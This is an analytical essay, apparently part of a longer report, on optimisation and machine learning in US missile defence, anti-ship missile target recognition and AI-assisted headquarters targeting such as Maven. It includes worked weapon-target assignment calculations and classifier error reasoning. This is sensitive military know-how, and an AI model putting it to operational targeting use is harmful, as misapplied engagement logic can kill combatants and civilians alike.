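V is the value that threat i would destroy if it got through, p is the probability that one weapon of type j stops it, and x is the number of those weapons assigned to it. The product Π gives the probability that every assigned shot misses. The sum Σ adds the losses over all threats. The total number of shots can't exceed the number of weapons available.

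For example, a ship might have three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of hitting. Missile A threatens something worth 10, and missile B something worth 4. With two shots at A and one at B, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.3, or 2.1. With one shot at A and two at B, it is 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3², or 3.36. The table's last column shows the expected loss if A is a harmless decoy.

| Shots at A | Shots at B | Expected loss if both are real | Expected loss if A is a decoy |
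|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.27 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.11 | 0.11 |

If A is labelled as a real missile worth 10, an optimiser will correctly choose to fire two shots at A and one at B. But if A is actually a decoy, B is the only real missile, and it has a 30% chance of getting through. Firing all three shots at B would have reduced that chance to under 3%. A better optimiser can't fix this, because the error was in identification.

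A better identification program can help by giving the probability that A is a decoy, so that the optimiser can reduce A's value in proportion. The best choice remains two shots at A until that probability reaches 60%, then changes to one at A and two at B. Ignoring A altogether is best only when the probability exceeds 96%. These thresholds are reliable only if the probability is accurate. A classifier that reports 97% when it is right 80% of the time would lead the ship to leave a real missile alone.

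The formula also has no penalty for hitting friendly forces. If the computer labels a returning fighter as a missile, shooting it down counts as a success. Engineers can add a penalty, but it works only if the computer assigns some probability to the contact being friendly.

Another assumption is that shots miss independently. Two interceptors with the same fault may both fail, in which case the second adds nothing. In the example, if any two interceptors fired at one target always hit or missed together, two shots at A and one at B would give an expected loss of 4.2, the same as one shot at A and two at B.

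### Solving it in time

When the interceptors are identical, a simple method finds the best allocation. It assigns each shot in turn to the threat where that shot most reduces the expected loss. This reduction is the shot's marginal return. The first shot at A saves 7, the first at B saves 2.8 and the second at A saves 2.1, so the method again assigns two shots to A and one to B. It can fail when weapons differ, as it did in the earlier example of the destroyer and the frigate.

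Large mixed cases are much harder. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Twenty different weapons and ten threats allow 10²⁰ assignments if every weapon fires. Researchers therefore use approximate methods, including genetic algorithms, which combine good candidate solutions to look for better ones. Ships also have to coordinate so that two of them don't waste missiles on the same target. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) proposes an algorithm that lets several agents divide targets among themselves while exchanging little data.

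The timing of shots can matter as much as their targets. Firing two interceptors together at one missile gives a 91% chance of a hit and uses both. Shoot-look-shoot, which means firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss, gives the same 91% chance but uses 1.3 interceptors on average. It requires enough time for a second launch and a reliable way to tell whether the first shot hit.

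*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) finds that one policy is best for such a defence if the goal is to clear the attack as quickly as possible or neutralise every threat by a deadline, and another is best if the goal is to use the magazine most efficiently. A commander has to tell the software which goal to pursue, because a ship with 30 seconds to respond and a full magazine has different needs from one that expects weeks of drone attacks.

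### What learned methods add

Reinforcement learning could produce an assignment policy by having a program defend a simulated ship against many thousands of raids and penalizing it for whatever gets through. Most of the computation happens ashore, so at sea the trained policy may need only milliseconds to choose an assignment, whereas an exact search might not finish before the missile arrives.

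Such a policy could also learn when to hold fire. The basic formula covers a single raid, so it always uses all three interceptors and leaves none for a missile that might arrive later. If that later missile is also worth 4, holding back the second shot at A is better when the chance of its arrival is above 75%. Conventional optimisation can make this calculation too, but the number of possible futures soon becomes too large to handle, and a learned approximation may then be useful.

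Beating random assignment shows very little about how good a learned policy is. Researchers should compare the policy with the exact optimum on small raids, and with the marginal-return rule and the better approximate methods on large ones, under the same time limit.

Even a fair win in simulation would leave doubts about real performance, because the simulated attackers behave as programmers expect and the hit probabilities come from tests or guesses. If real interceptors hit 50% of the time instead of 70%, an engineer can enter the new figure in an optimiser, but a learned policy trained only on 70% would need retraining. Vasankari's difficulty in moving learned behaviour out of the simulator applies here too.

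*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* proposes a large language model for assignments that change during an attack. It argues that most methods choose targets and plan the interceptors' paths separately, which often gives worse results. That seems right for fast, manoeuvring threats, but it isn't a reason to prefer a language model over other ways of solving the two together. A language model can also take seconds to answer and may propose an impossible assignment. As a safeguard, a conventional program can score any proposal with the formula almost instantly, and use the marginal-return answer if that is better. The check would not catch a wrong identity or value, because both answers would depend on it.

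Machine learning may be more useful for improving those inputs. Work argues that better data-fusion software might have prevented the US cruiser Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed 290 people. He blames the overload of commanders facing several threats at once. But better software might not have been enough. The ship's recordings later showed that its Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending, so the crew could also have missed a classifier's correct answer.

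*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) also uses the Vincennes case to explain the need for AI. Johnson and Green, who later published the map of 28 functions, supervised the project at the Naval Postgraduate School. The other three accidents it uses are two collisions and a grounding, none of which involved firing a weapon.

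### What the US Navy has fielded, tested and requested

The clearest fielded change is conventional. After the destroyer Carney shot down three Houthi missiles on 19 October 2023, the Navy set up a round-the-clock watch to support ships in the Red Sea. Eckstein (2024), in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, reports that ships sent in an account of each engagement and their radar and combat-system data. Specialists from the Navy, Johns Hopkins University and Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, reviewed this material for possible changes to tactics, settings and software. The Abraham Lincoln strike group tested some of the new software before the Navy sent it to ships in the Middle East.

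A process called Aegis Speed to Capability let the Navy install these small changes without waiting for the next major version. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, whose centre led the work, claimed "a significant increase in capability" and said the updates helped ships counter drones. He gave no figures and would not describe the updates, for security reasons. People studied the recordings and then changed the program, and nothing in his account indicates that the software itself uses machine learning.

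Faster updates have drawbacks. Filipoff warns in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that frequent software changes make it harder for crews to keep their skills current and can require regular retraining. Updates also fix only the problems that someone has recognised and prioritised. Gettysburg's identification equipment was still failing nine months after Marks spoke.

Combat in 2026 provides more evidence that the ships can defend themselves, but it doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. Naval Today's *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026) credits USS Spruance with those kills, and Hlad (2026), in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*, credits USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. with warding off scores of Iranian missiles and drones. Petersen also provided ballistic missile defence for vessels passing through the Strait of Hormuz,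 according to Military Times' *First elements of USS Abraham Lincoln strike group return home* (2026). WTKR's *USS Truxtun homecoming*, citing CBS News, reports that boats, missiles and drones attacked two other destroyers, Truxtun and Mason, but hit neither. Aircraft helped defend those two ships, and none of the accounts states how often the ships fired automatically or how many interceptors they used for each kill.

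In tests at sea, ships have successfully fired at targets beyond their own horizon using another sensor's data. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, recorded three successful live firings of one such system in June 2014. It judged that the Navy had demonstrated a basic capability, but that its effectiveness under realistic conditions was still "undetermined", although the Navy planned to deploy it the following year.

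The Integrated Combat System would go further by choosing a joint response for a group of ships. Eckstein reported in February 2023 that it was still a concept, and that Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, expected it to become a formal programme within two or three years. Pyle said the ships' combat systems would jointly select a course of action based on the ships' positions, missile stocks and other factors, and decision aids would help people act on it quickly. Missile stocks matter because the best-placed ship may also have the fewest interceptors left. Choosing the joint response is the assignment problem for a whole group, and optimisation could do much of it without machine learning.

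Shephard Media's *US Navy seeks AI software suppliers to bolster air and missile defence* describes a request for information, which is market research and does not commit the Navy to buying anything. The Navy wanted AI that would make planning faster and more effective in a set of tools called the Collaborative Integrated Air and Missile Defence Planning Programme. Mistakes are easier to catch in planning than in firing, because staff deciding where to station ships the next day have time to check a suggestion, compare it with alternatives and reject it.

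### Missile defence across land and space

Armies face the same assignment problem, with launchers and radars spread over a wider area. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), built by Northrop Grumman, connects equipment that previously worked only within its own battery, so a Patriot launcher can fire at a target that a different radar is tracking. The software was unstable in a 2016 trial with soldiers, but by August 2020 soldiers were using it to shoot down test missiles in New Mexico. The Army approved full production in 2023. The intercept tests support the claim that the network can pass on good enough data for an intercept, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a large raid with damaged links and friendly aircraft overhead.

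C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management and Communications) connects US missile-defence radars, satellites and interceptors around the world. In a planned test near Hawaii in November 2020, the destroyer John Finn used tracking data from this network to shoot down one target representing an intercontinental missile. The test demonstrated that a ship could fire on remote data. In space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down, so even a network that tracks both perfectly must tell them apart to assign interceptors effectively.

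Golden Dome is mostly a plan. President Trump announced the design in May 2025, pricing it at $175 billion and aiming to complete it in about three years. It would combine existing defences with new ones, including interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles while their engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile burns for roughly three to five minutes. If it burns for four, and the network takes one minute to detect it and decide, an interceptor averaging 5 kilometres a second can reach 900 kilometres. Every further 30 seconds of deciding cuts that reach by 150 kilometres, so the pressure to automate would be at least as strong as on a ship. When Trump announced the plan, no public test had shown an interceptor in orbit hitting a missile while its engines were burning. Contracts awarded since then pay companies to attempt it, but they don't show that the interceptors or the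 software controlling them will work.

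## Machine learning in missiles

An interceptor usually meets its target within a minute or two of launch, while the ship or its network tracks both. A long-range anti-ship missile may fly for a quarter of an hour towards a moving ship that its launcher can't see, so the missile has to find the ship on its own and may have to pick it out from others nearby. The US Navy and the missiles' makers describe this ability openly but are much vaguer about the software behind it. What they have published fits older recognition methods at least as well as machine learning.

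### From planning to impact

Before launch, planners give the missile a route and a description of its target. A product sheet from Kongsberg (2023), the Norwegian maker of the Naval Strike Missile (NSM), describes a planning tool that sets waypoints and recognition criteria as specific as the class of ship. Planners can also mark "no attack" zones. NSM firings in Norway in 2012 and 2013 tested, among other things, whether the missile avoided attacking inside these zones, according to a briefing hosted by NDIA (2014), a US defence-industry association.

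The launching ship then needs to know where the target is. DOT&E's *Over-The-Horizon Weapon System (OTH-WS)*, a test report on the US Navy's NSM launcher, explains that other ships or aircraft send this position by radio. The missile needs no support from the ship after launch.

In the middle of the flight, the missile mainly has to track its own position. Inertial navigation adds up every acceleration and turn since launch, so small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the missile 500 metres off after 1,000 seconds. Satellite navigation corrects these errors, and over land the missile can also compare the height of the ground with a stored map. A Kongsberg press release (2023) lists all three methods for the NSM.

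The missile starts its search near the target's predicted position. During a 1,000-second flight, a ship moving at 15 metres a second (about 29 knots) can travel up to 15 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 700 square kilometres. If the sighting was ten minutes old at launch, the area grows to about 1,800 square kilometres. An update 100 seconds before arrival reduces it to about 7 square kilometres.

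Once the seeker has found the ship, the missile steers by conventional equations that keep the ship's bearing constant as the distance shrinks, the same sign by which sailors recognise a collision course.

| Stage | What it requires | Use of a data link |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A route, a target description and any forbidden areas | Brings in reports about the target |
| Launch | A recent target position | Necessary if another ship or aircraft found the target |
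| Midcourse | The missile's own position | Optional; can report new threats or a new target position |
| Search | A seeker and a way to recognise the target | Optional; can shrink the search area |
| Terminal guidance | A steady view of the target | None |

A missile can therefore complete its attack without a link after launch. Calling it back always requires one.

### Two ways to recognise a ship

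Automatic target recognition means deciding by computer what an object in a sensor's view is. The older method compares the view with stored templates. For an infrared image, the program scales the template to the right size and calculates how well the light and dark areas line up:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) ÷ √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here a and b are the brightness of the same point in the image and the template, and ā and b̄ are the averages. A perfect match gives 1 and unrelated pictures give about 0. Ships look different from each angle, so covering ten classes at five-degree intervals takes 720 templates. The program accepts the best match if its score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8.

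The newer method uses a trained network. Its input can be an image or a radar return, such as the pattern of strong and weak echoes along a ship's length. It produces a raw score z for each class and usually converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

If a network sorts ships into three classes and gives a ship scores of 4 for frigate, 1 for tanker and 0 for container ship, the probability of frigate is 94%.

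Suppose both programs must classify a cable-laying ship, a type new to them. The template program's best match is poor, perhaps 0.5, so it rejects the ship. The network has to divide 100% among the three classes it was trained on. Even if its scores are very low, at −6, −9 and −10, the result is again 94% frigate, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Engineers can add a class for "anything else" or reject low raw scores, but they then need examples of the unusual ships the missile might encounter.

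Templates tend instead to reject correct targets. A frigate with a new mast, or one half hidden by rain, may score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch the altered frigate but also accept more merchant ships as targets. A network trained on varied images copes better with such changes, which is the main reason to use one, but its mistakes are harder to explain. An engineer can lay a template over an image and see where they differ, whereas a network may be relying partly on something irrelevant, such as waves if most of its frigate pictures showed rough seas.

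### What official documents and makers disclose

US Navy and Air Force aircraft launch the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). According to DARPA's *LRASM*, the missile grew out of a demonstration that the US military research agency ran from 2009 to 2013. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* describes how LRASM flies to an initial point using GPS, then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the target and guide itself in. An earlier DOT&E entry lists a radio-frequency sensor and an infrared sensor.

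*Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page by NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft and their weapons, says the missile uses "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" to find specific targets from less precise information. It also claims that the missile depends less on reconnaissance aircraft, network links and GPS. The *LRASM Media Kit* from Lockheed Martin, the missile's maker, says LRASM engages "pre-determined targets". That suggests people choose the target in advance, but the target could be one particular ship or any ship of a chosen class.

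The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* (2024) goes further than the official accounts, reporting that LRASM can change course by itself to avoid defences it detects, and that near the target its infrared seeker classifies ships using parameters in a stored library. DOT&E confirms that the missile has a "threat target library" and that the next version, C-3, will improve it.

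Most public detail on the NSM comes from Kongsberg. The company says in its product sheet that the seeker autonomously locates, recognises, classifies and homes in on a target, and its *2025 KDA missile Brochure* (2025) adds that the seeker picks a precise hit point for each class of ship. On its product page, *Naval Strike Missile (NSM)*, Kongsberg claims that recognition "ensures" the missile detects and recognises the correct target. No recognition method can guarantee that, and the company gives no error rate.

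None of these descriptions confirms machine learning. A stored library of ship characteristics sounds like the older approach, although a maker could load a newly trained network and call it a library update. The first versions of both missiles probably didn't rely on deep networks, though later software might. Deep networks began to overtake other ways of recognising images in 2012. NSM test firings in California had begun in 2006, and DARPA's LRASM demonstration was well under way before 2012.

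#### What the tests have established

Public test reports contain little about target recognition. DOT&E found "multiple hardware and software failures" in the first version of LRASM, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon's weapons tester has an update on the Navy's new long-range* (2021). The Navy fielded an improved version, LRASM 1.1, in November 2023, before its dedicated operational tests. In March 2024 the Navy fired four at a moving target at sea. DOT&E concluded that the missile could hit its target under benign conditions, but DOT&E had too little data to judge the missile's effectiveness.

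DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that F/A-18 fighters fired seven missiles at a moving target in March 2025, in a more realistic and demanding scenario than the previous test. The office reserved the results for a classified report. The public report mentions no neutral ships near the target, so even seven hits would be weak evidence that LRASM can tell a warship from a cargo ship. Naval Today's *US Navy moves forward with F-35C LRASM testing* (2026) covers another series of flights that ended in April 2026, but these tested how the F-35C handles with the missile under its wings.

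The Navy also test-fired the NSM in July and September 2024. In July 2025 DOT&E stopped overseeing the operational testing of the launcher and missile, so it will not publish its own judgement of their effectiveness. The Navy plans to finish that testing in fiscal year 2027, after a set of simulations.

A third missile, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, is still in development. It adds a seeker for ships to a cruise missile that navies have long used against land targets. The Navy carried out a quick assessment in the summer of 2025, but DOT&E had too little data to judge the missile's effectiveness and noted that the Navy had not yet written the programme's requirements. DOT&E's entry on the missile does not mention machine learning either.

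### Missiles that share data

If several missiles attack a group of ships and each independently picks the ship that best fits its instructions, they may all hit the same one. By exchanging sensor data, they can divide the targets between them. This is the weapon-assignment problem of the previous section from the attacker's side. The War Zone reports that LRASM's data link allows this kind of cooperation. DOT&E doesn't disclose whether the seven missiles in the 2025 test used it.

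Sharing could also improve recognition, but the gain depends on how often the missiles make the same mistakes, as with two classifiers on a ship. Suppose each of three missiles has a 5% chance of mistaking a merchant ship for a frigate. If their mistakes are independent and they attack only when at least two agree, the chance of a wrong attack falls to about 0.7%. If two simply use the third's classification, the chance stays at 5%, and three missiles hit the merchant ship instead of one. Real missiles carry the same software and library, so their chance of a wrong attack would be somewhere in between.

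### A merchant ship near the target

A missile flying at 300 metres a second would take 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, to reach an enemy frigate 300 kilometres from the ship that launched it. That distance is about the range in Kongsberg's 2025 brochure, and well within the 300 nautical miles that Navy Times gives for LRASM. If a merchant ship is 10 kilometres from the frigate at launch and moving at 7 metres a second, it could be as little as 3 kilometres from the frigate's launch-time position when the missile arrives. The frigate could by then be up to 15 kilometres from that position in any direction, so either ship might come into the seeker's view first.

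The launching officer knows the frigate's reported position, the age of that report and probably the frigate's class. The officer may also have the merchant ship's AIS broadcast, if its crew has left AIS on and the data are genuine. Nobody on the launching ship knows where the two ships will be 17 minutes later. The officer could mark a no-attack zone around the merchant ship, but the zone would need a radius of at least 7 kilometres to cover everywhere that ship might go. It would also protect the frigate if the frigate sailed into it.

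Selecting the target involves several people and one program. An officer decides to attack a frigate of a certain class in a certain area, and planners turn that decision into recognition criteria. The developers decided what counts as a match earlier, when they built the recognition library. The missile then applies the criteria and the library to the ships in front of it. If it wrongly matches a merchant ship, it hits a ship that no person chose instead of the frigate the officer intended.

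Recalling the missile would be difficult. The horizon formula for radar also applies to radio, so an antenna 20 metres above the sea loses direct contact with a missile flying at 10 metres after about 31 kilometres, less than two minutes into the flight. An aircraft at 10,000 metres could in principle keep contact for more than 400 kilometres. The 2014 briefing presented Link 16 as a new feature of the Joint Strike Missile, a close relative of the NSM, that Kongsberg could later add to the NSM. LRASM already has a link, and version C-3 is due to get one that reaches beyond the line of sight, but public descriptions cover threat updates and cooperation, not an order to abort.

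A link is also useless until someone notices the problem. If a drone spots the merchant ship 12 minutes after launch, the missile is 84 kilometres from the target area. The officer then has 280 seconds to receive the report, decide and get an order to the missile.

#### Fewer wrong hits, or more launches

The case for onboard recognition is that a simple radar seeker can lock on to whatever large echo it finds. In December 1988, during a US Navy exercise near Hawaii, a Harpoon anti-ship missile locked on to an Indian merchant ship, the Jag Vivek, that had strayed into the range. The missile carried no explosive, but it killed a crew member.

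Suppose the frigate and the merchant are equally likely to come into view first. A seeker that attacks the first ship it finds hits the merchant half the time. Now add a recognition program with invented error rates, which accepts the frigate 90% of the time and wrongly accepts the merchant 5% of the time. The missile then hits the frigate in about 88% of attacks and the merchant in about 3%, and finds no match in the remaining 9% or so. If the frigate has left the area, the simple seeker always hits the merchant, while the seeker with recognition hits it 5% of the time. Recognition would have to be very poor to do worse than no recognition in the same attack.

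However, officers may not launch the same attacks with a better seeker. An officer whose missile can't tell ships apart has a strong reason to hold fire until the area is clear. If merchant ships are nearby in only 2 of every 100 launches, the simple seeker causes about one wrong hit per 100 launches. An officer who trusts the recognition program might fire into much busier water. If merchant ships are nearby in 60 of every 100 launches, the better seeker causes between one and two wrong hits. NAVAIR promotes LRASM partly on its ability to work from less precise information, so this change in behaviour is a realistic concern. Commanders could prevent it by keeping the old launch rules for the new missile, but they would then lose some of its advantage.

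Recognizing a ship's class is also not enough to decide whether to attack the ship. Greece and Turkey both operate MEKO 200 frigates, so a missile that identifies the class perfectly could still hit the wrong country's ship. The hull also doesn't show whether the crew has surrendered. A person watching live video might notice a white flag or a different ensign, but the launching officer in this case has no video. The officer sees as little of the target area as with an older missile, but now relies on the missile's software to distinguish between the ships there.

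The outcome then depends largely on what the missile does when nothing matches its target well. If it ends its flight harmlessly in the sea, recognition works as an extra check on the officer's decision. If it attacks the closest match it can find, and the frigate has already gone, it will hit the merchant ship. It isn't clear from public descriptions of LRASM and the NSM which of these the missiles do.

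## AI in headquarters and joint networks

Choosing targets on a warship usually involves a few contacts and takes minutes, but a headquarters ashore may have to choose among thousands of buildings, launchers and ships across a region for weeks. The US military does much of this work on one platform, the Maven Smart System, which it used heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials say Maven has made it much quicker to find targets and pass them to the forces that strike them, but they and their critics disagree about how much that speed achieved.

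### What a headquarters decides

A ship's combat system deals mostly with objects coming towards the ship or its group. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, also deals with fixed targets such as bridges, depots and command posts. Its staff combine reports from many organisations into a picture of the region, nominate targets, rank them, match them to aircraft and missiles, and assess what the strikes did.

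A destroyer can rank incoming missiles by time to arrival, but the value of a bridge depends on the commander's aims and often on what happens to other targets. Suppose an enemy division can cross a river by either of two bridges. Destroying both would stop it, but destroying one would only send it over the other. If the staff value each bridge at 5 and a fuel depot at 4, a program with one missile left will choose a bridge and gain nothing. The weapon-assignment formula adds up each target's separate value, so someone has to specify in the program that destroying one bridge is worthless unless the other is destroyed too.

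Most uses of machine learning in a headquarters, including ranking, depend on staff first joining the data, because software can't compare records that sit in separate systems. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the older method as "swivel chair" work. Analysts read data from several systems on separate screens and type them into another system, partly because the sources use different formats and secrecy levels.

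### How Maven turns data into a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, and Palantir took over, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026).

*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes how Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) also lists radar, signals intelligence and historical databases. The software has to convert all of this data to common coordinates and times, then work out which reports describe the same object. If a satellite sees a launcher at 10:02 and a drone sees one five kilometres away at 10:20, there may be two launchers, or the same one may have moved, since a truck at 50 kilometres an hour could cover 15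 kilometres in that time. Ships face the same problem, but their radars scan again every few seconds.

An image-detection network scans each picture and marks anything that resembles a type of object it was trained to recognise, usually with a score. If one satellite image covers nine square kilometres, covering Iran once would take about 183,000 images, and an analyst spending five minutes on each would need more than 15,000 hours. The network reduces these images to a shortlist. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with the detections marked. Analysts can reject a false detection on the shortlist, but they won't see an object that the network missed unless they also check unmarked images.

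Detections and other reports then appear on a shared map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described it to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war". Each white dot on the map gives details such as coordinates, elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly. Sharing the map saves a lot of copying, but it also means a wrong label reaches everyone who uses it.

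Staff can turn a dot into a target file and send it to the people who must approve it. They used to print these files and wait hours or days for a superior's signature, according to Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article that draws on the Financial Times. An expert cited in the article says AI has cut the process to minutes or even seconds. But sending a file electronically doesn't require machine learning, so AI doesn't account for all the time saved.

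The amount of review depends on the target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who say Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, although these checks did not prevent a strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war. There is no time for such a check on a launcher that will drive away in half an hour. Albergotti reports that the military's AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets, so it tends to contribute most where people have the least time to review its output.

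Maven also helps to choose a weapon and estimate the damage after a strike, according to Newsbeast. Pairing weapons with targets is the assignment problem again, with more constraints. For example, an aircraft needs enough fuel to reach the target, and its bomb must be able to break through the roof. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, but a collapsed roof doesn't prove that a launcher was inside.

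The last column of the table describes usual US practice, which commanders can shorten for urgent targets.

| Step | What it produces | Who checks or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining data | Records with common places and times | Data managers choose the sources; nobody approves each record |
| Image detection | Marked objects with labels | An image analyst |
| Common display | A shared map of the region | Watch staff, who correct errors they notice |
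| Target workflow | A file with evidence and a priority | Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander |
| Weapon pairing | A proposed aircraft or missile for each target | The commander or an officer with delegated authority |
| Damage assessment | An estimate of what the strike did | An analyst; the commander decides whether to strike again |

### Where language models come in

The Pentagon added language models to Maven, a platform that already had image detection and a map. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes that Anthropic's model Claude gave Maven "an additional reasoning layer" during the war. Mail.ru's *FT*, a Russian news summary, relays a more specific Washington Post report from March 2026. The Post's sources said the US military used Maven with Claude to select hundreds of targets,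 supply their exact coordinates, set priorities and analyse the results after the strikes. It is unclear from this account which of these tasks Claude did and which the rest of Maven did.

That division of labour affects what can go wrong. Ordinary software copies coordinates from a record, whereas a language model writes them out as text and can get a digit wrong. An error of one hundredth of a degree of latitude moves the point by 1.1 kilometres. Designers can avoid such errors by having the model identify the record and ordinary software fetch the coordinates. A badly reasoned priority is harder to catch because there is no record to check it against.

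Language models also help staff deal with large volumes of text. Terrill reports that officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages a day. At two minutes a page, people would need 200,000 hours to read one day's text. Staff can therefore see most of it only through searches, alerts or summaries, and are unlikely to notice what the software left out.

Staff who don't use Maven can get language models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools. Defense One reports that the portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, recently added tools from OpenAI and xAI. It also reports that the Pentagon is exploring AI for drafting contracts and giving legal advice, with people still involved.

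### The plan to link all the services

Maven can use only the data that the services, intelligence agencies and allies share with it. In 2019 the Pentagon set out a plan called Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. In 2023 it renamed the plan Combined JADC2 (CJADC2) to include allies.

Officials first promoted CJADC2 as connecting "every sensor to every shooter". With 1,000 sensors and 1,000 weapons, that would mean a million possible pairs, most of them useless. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. CJADC2 is now a concept to guide what the services buy, rather than the single network or product once planned. In October 2024, its planners listed 12 functions that the resulting systems should perform, including following targets across domains,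 generating courses of action and distributing rules of engagement.

GAO auditors have found slow progress. USNI News' *GAO Report on Emerging Pentagon Battle Management Programs* (2023) reproduces GAO's finding that the Pentagon hadn't yet determined which existing systems would contribute, and that the Air Force had delivered nothing from its part of the plan. By April 2025, GAO thought the vision had become clearer, but the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress, and officials at several commands couldn't explain how their projects contributed. GAO recommended creating such a framework, sharing lessons from experiments, and tackling the main obstacles. It lists all three recommendations as open, meaning it has not confirmed that the Pentagon has carried them out.

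Better algorithms would not remove most of the obstacles to sharing data across joint networks. Some companies' software has proprietary connections that other programs can't easily use. Secrecy labels, which officials find hard to change, can also keep data from allies. Officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that even when the United States has agreements with both Australia and Japan, it can't put them on the same network unless they have also agreed to share data with each other. Ten countries would need 45 such agreements to cover every pair. *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), an article in the US military magazine The Watch, describes allies operating in "a unified, connected network", but GAO's example suggests that this is still largely an aim.

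Smaller experiments have gone better. Central Command told GAO that data-sharing methods from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and its officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. The command's own figure and the corps's forecast don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

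Spending has continued despite the gaps in planning. ExecutiveBiz's *Beyond Aircraft & Missiles* (2026) reports a request of $1.04 billion for the Air Force's part of CJADC2 in fiscal year 2027, up from about $871 million. MeriTalk's *GAO* covers an August 2026 audit of the Army's new command network, for which the Army had requested about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2026. GAO found that the Army had not estimated the network's lifetime cost or set a detailed schedule for which units would get it. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. Officials estimate that fully equipping one division would cost more than $1 billion, which implies more than $11 billion for the divisions alone. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations.

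The Pentagon is increasingly buying a single product, Maven, for its joint headquarters. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes more than $2 billion for command-and-control licences and engineering support, with more than $1.5 billion of it for Maven, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. A common product could end some of the duplication that GAO criticised, though officials had told GAO that they worried about being locked in to one supplier.

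### Project Overmatch and the fleet headquarters

Project Overmatch, the Navy's part of the joint plan, is building a shared set of networks and software called the Naval Operational Architecture. The Navy wants to spread its ships over a wide area so that an enemy can't find and attack them all at once. The farther apart the ships are, the more they depend on satellites and long-range radio, which an enemy can jam. Overmatch is supposed to keep data moving under those conditions. GAO could not determine how much Overmatch, or the other services' projects, contributed to CJADC2.

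Maritime Operations Centers are the headquarters from which the Navy's fleet commanders direct operations. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026) reports that Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner told a conference that AI is already active in the centres in three areas: making sense of large amounts of data, generating courses of action, and automating exchanges between machines. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza told the same conference about AI that would anticipate an adversary's actions, but he spoke in the future tense. The centres probably have some working tools, but this kind of prediction is still a plan.

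Generating options and predicting an enemy's actions require very different data. Suppose a fleet commander wants a destroyer to travel 2,000 kilometres within two days. A program can calculate that the ship must average about 22.5 knots, check its fuel and compare it with a slower ship that carries more missiles. GAO describes a similar improvement at Central Command, where planners used to combine operational and logistics information in documents and slides. After the Pentagon joined two data systems, they could see supply problems with a proposed plan immediately. Predicting an enemy admiral's next move would require records of comparable decisions, and few exist. A language model can write a plausible prediction anyway, so staff would need to record how often its predictions came true.

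The Navy also wants the centres to keep working when satellite links fail. BryerJoyner told GovCIO Media that each would rely on its own computers and stored data until it could reconnect to the cloud. While disconnected, two centres can form different pictures of the situation. If one labels a ship hostile and the other labels it neutral, the software or an officer has to settle the conflict when the link returns. The same design would allow portable centres, ranging in size from a few cases carried on an aircraft to seven shipping containers.

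### Maven's growth and the strikes on Iran

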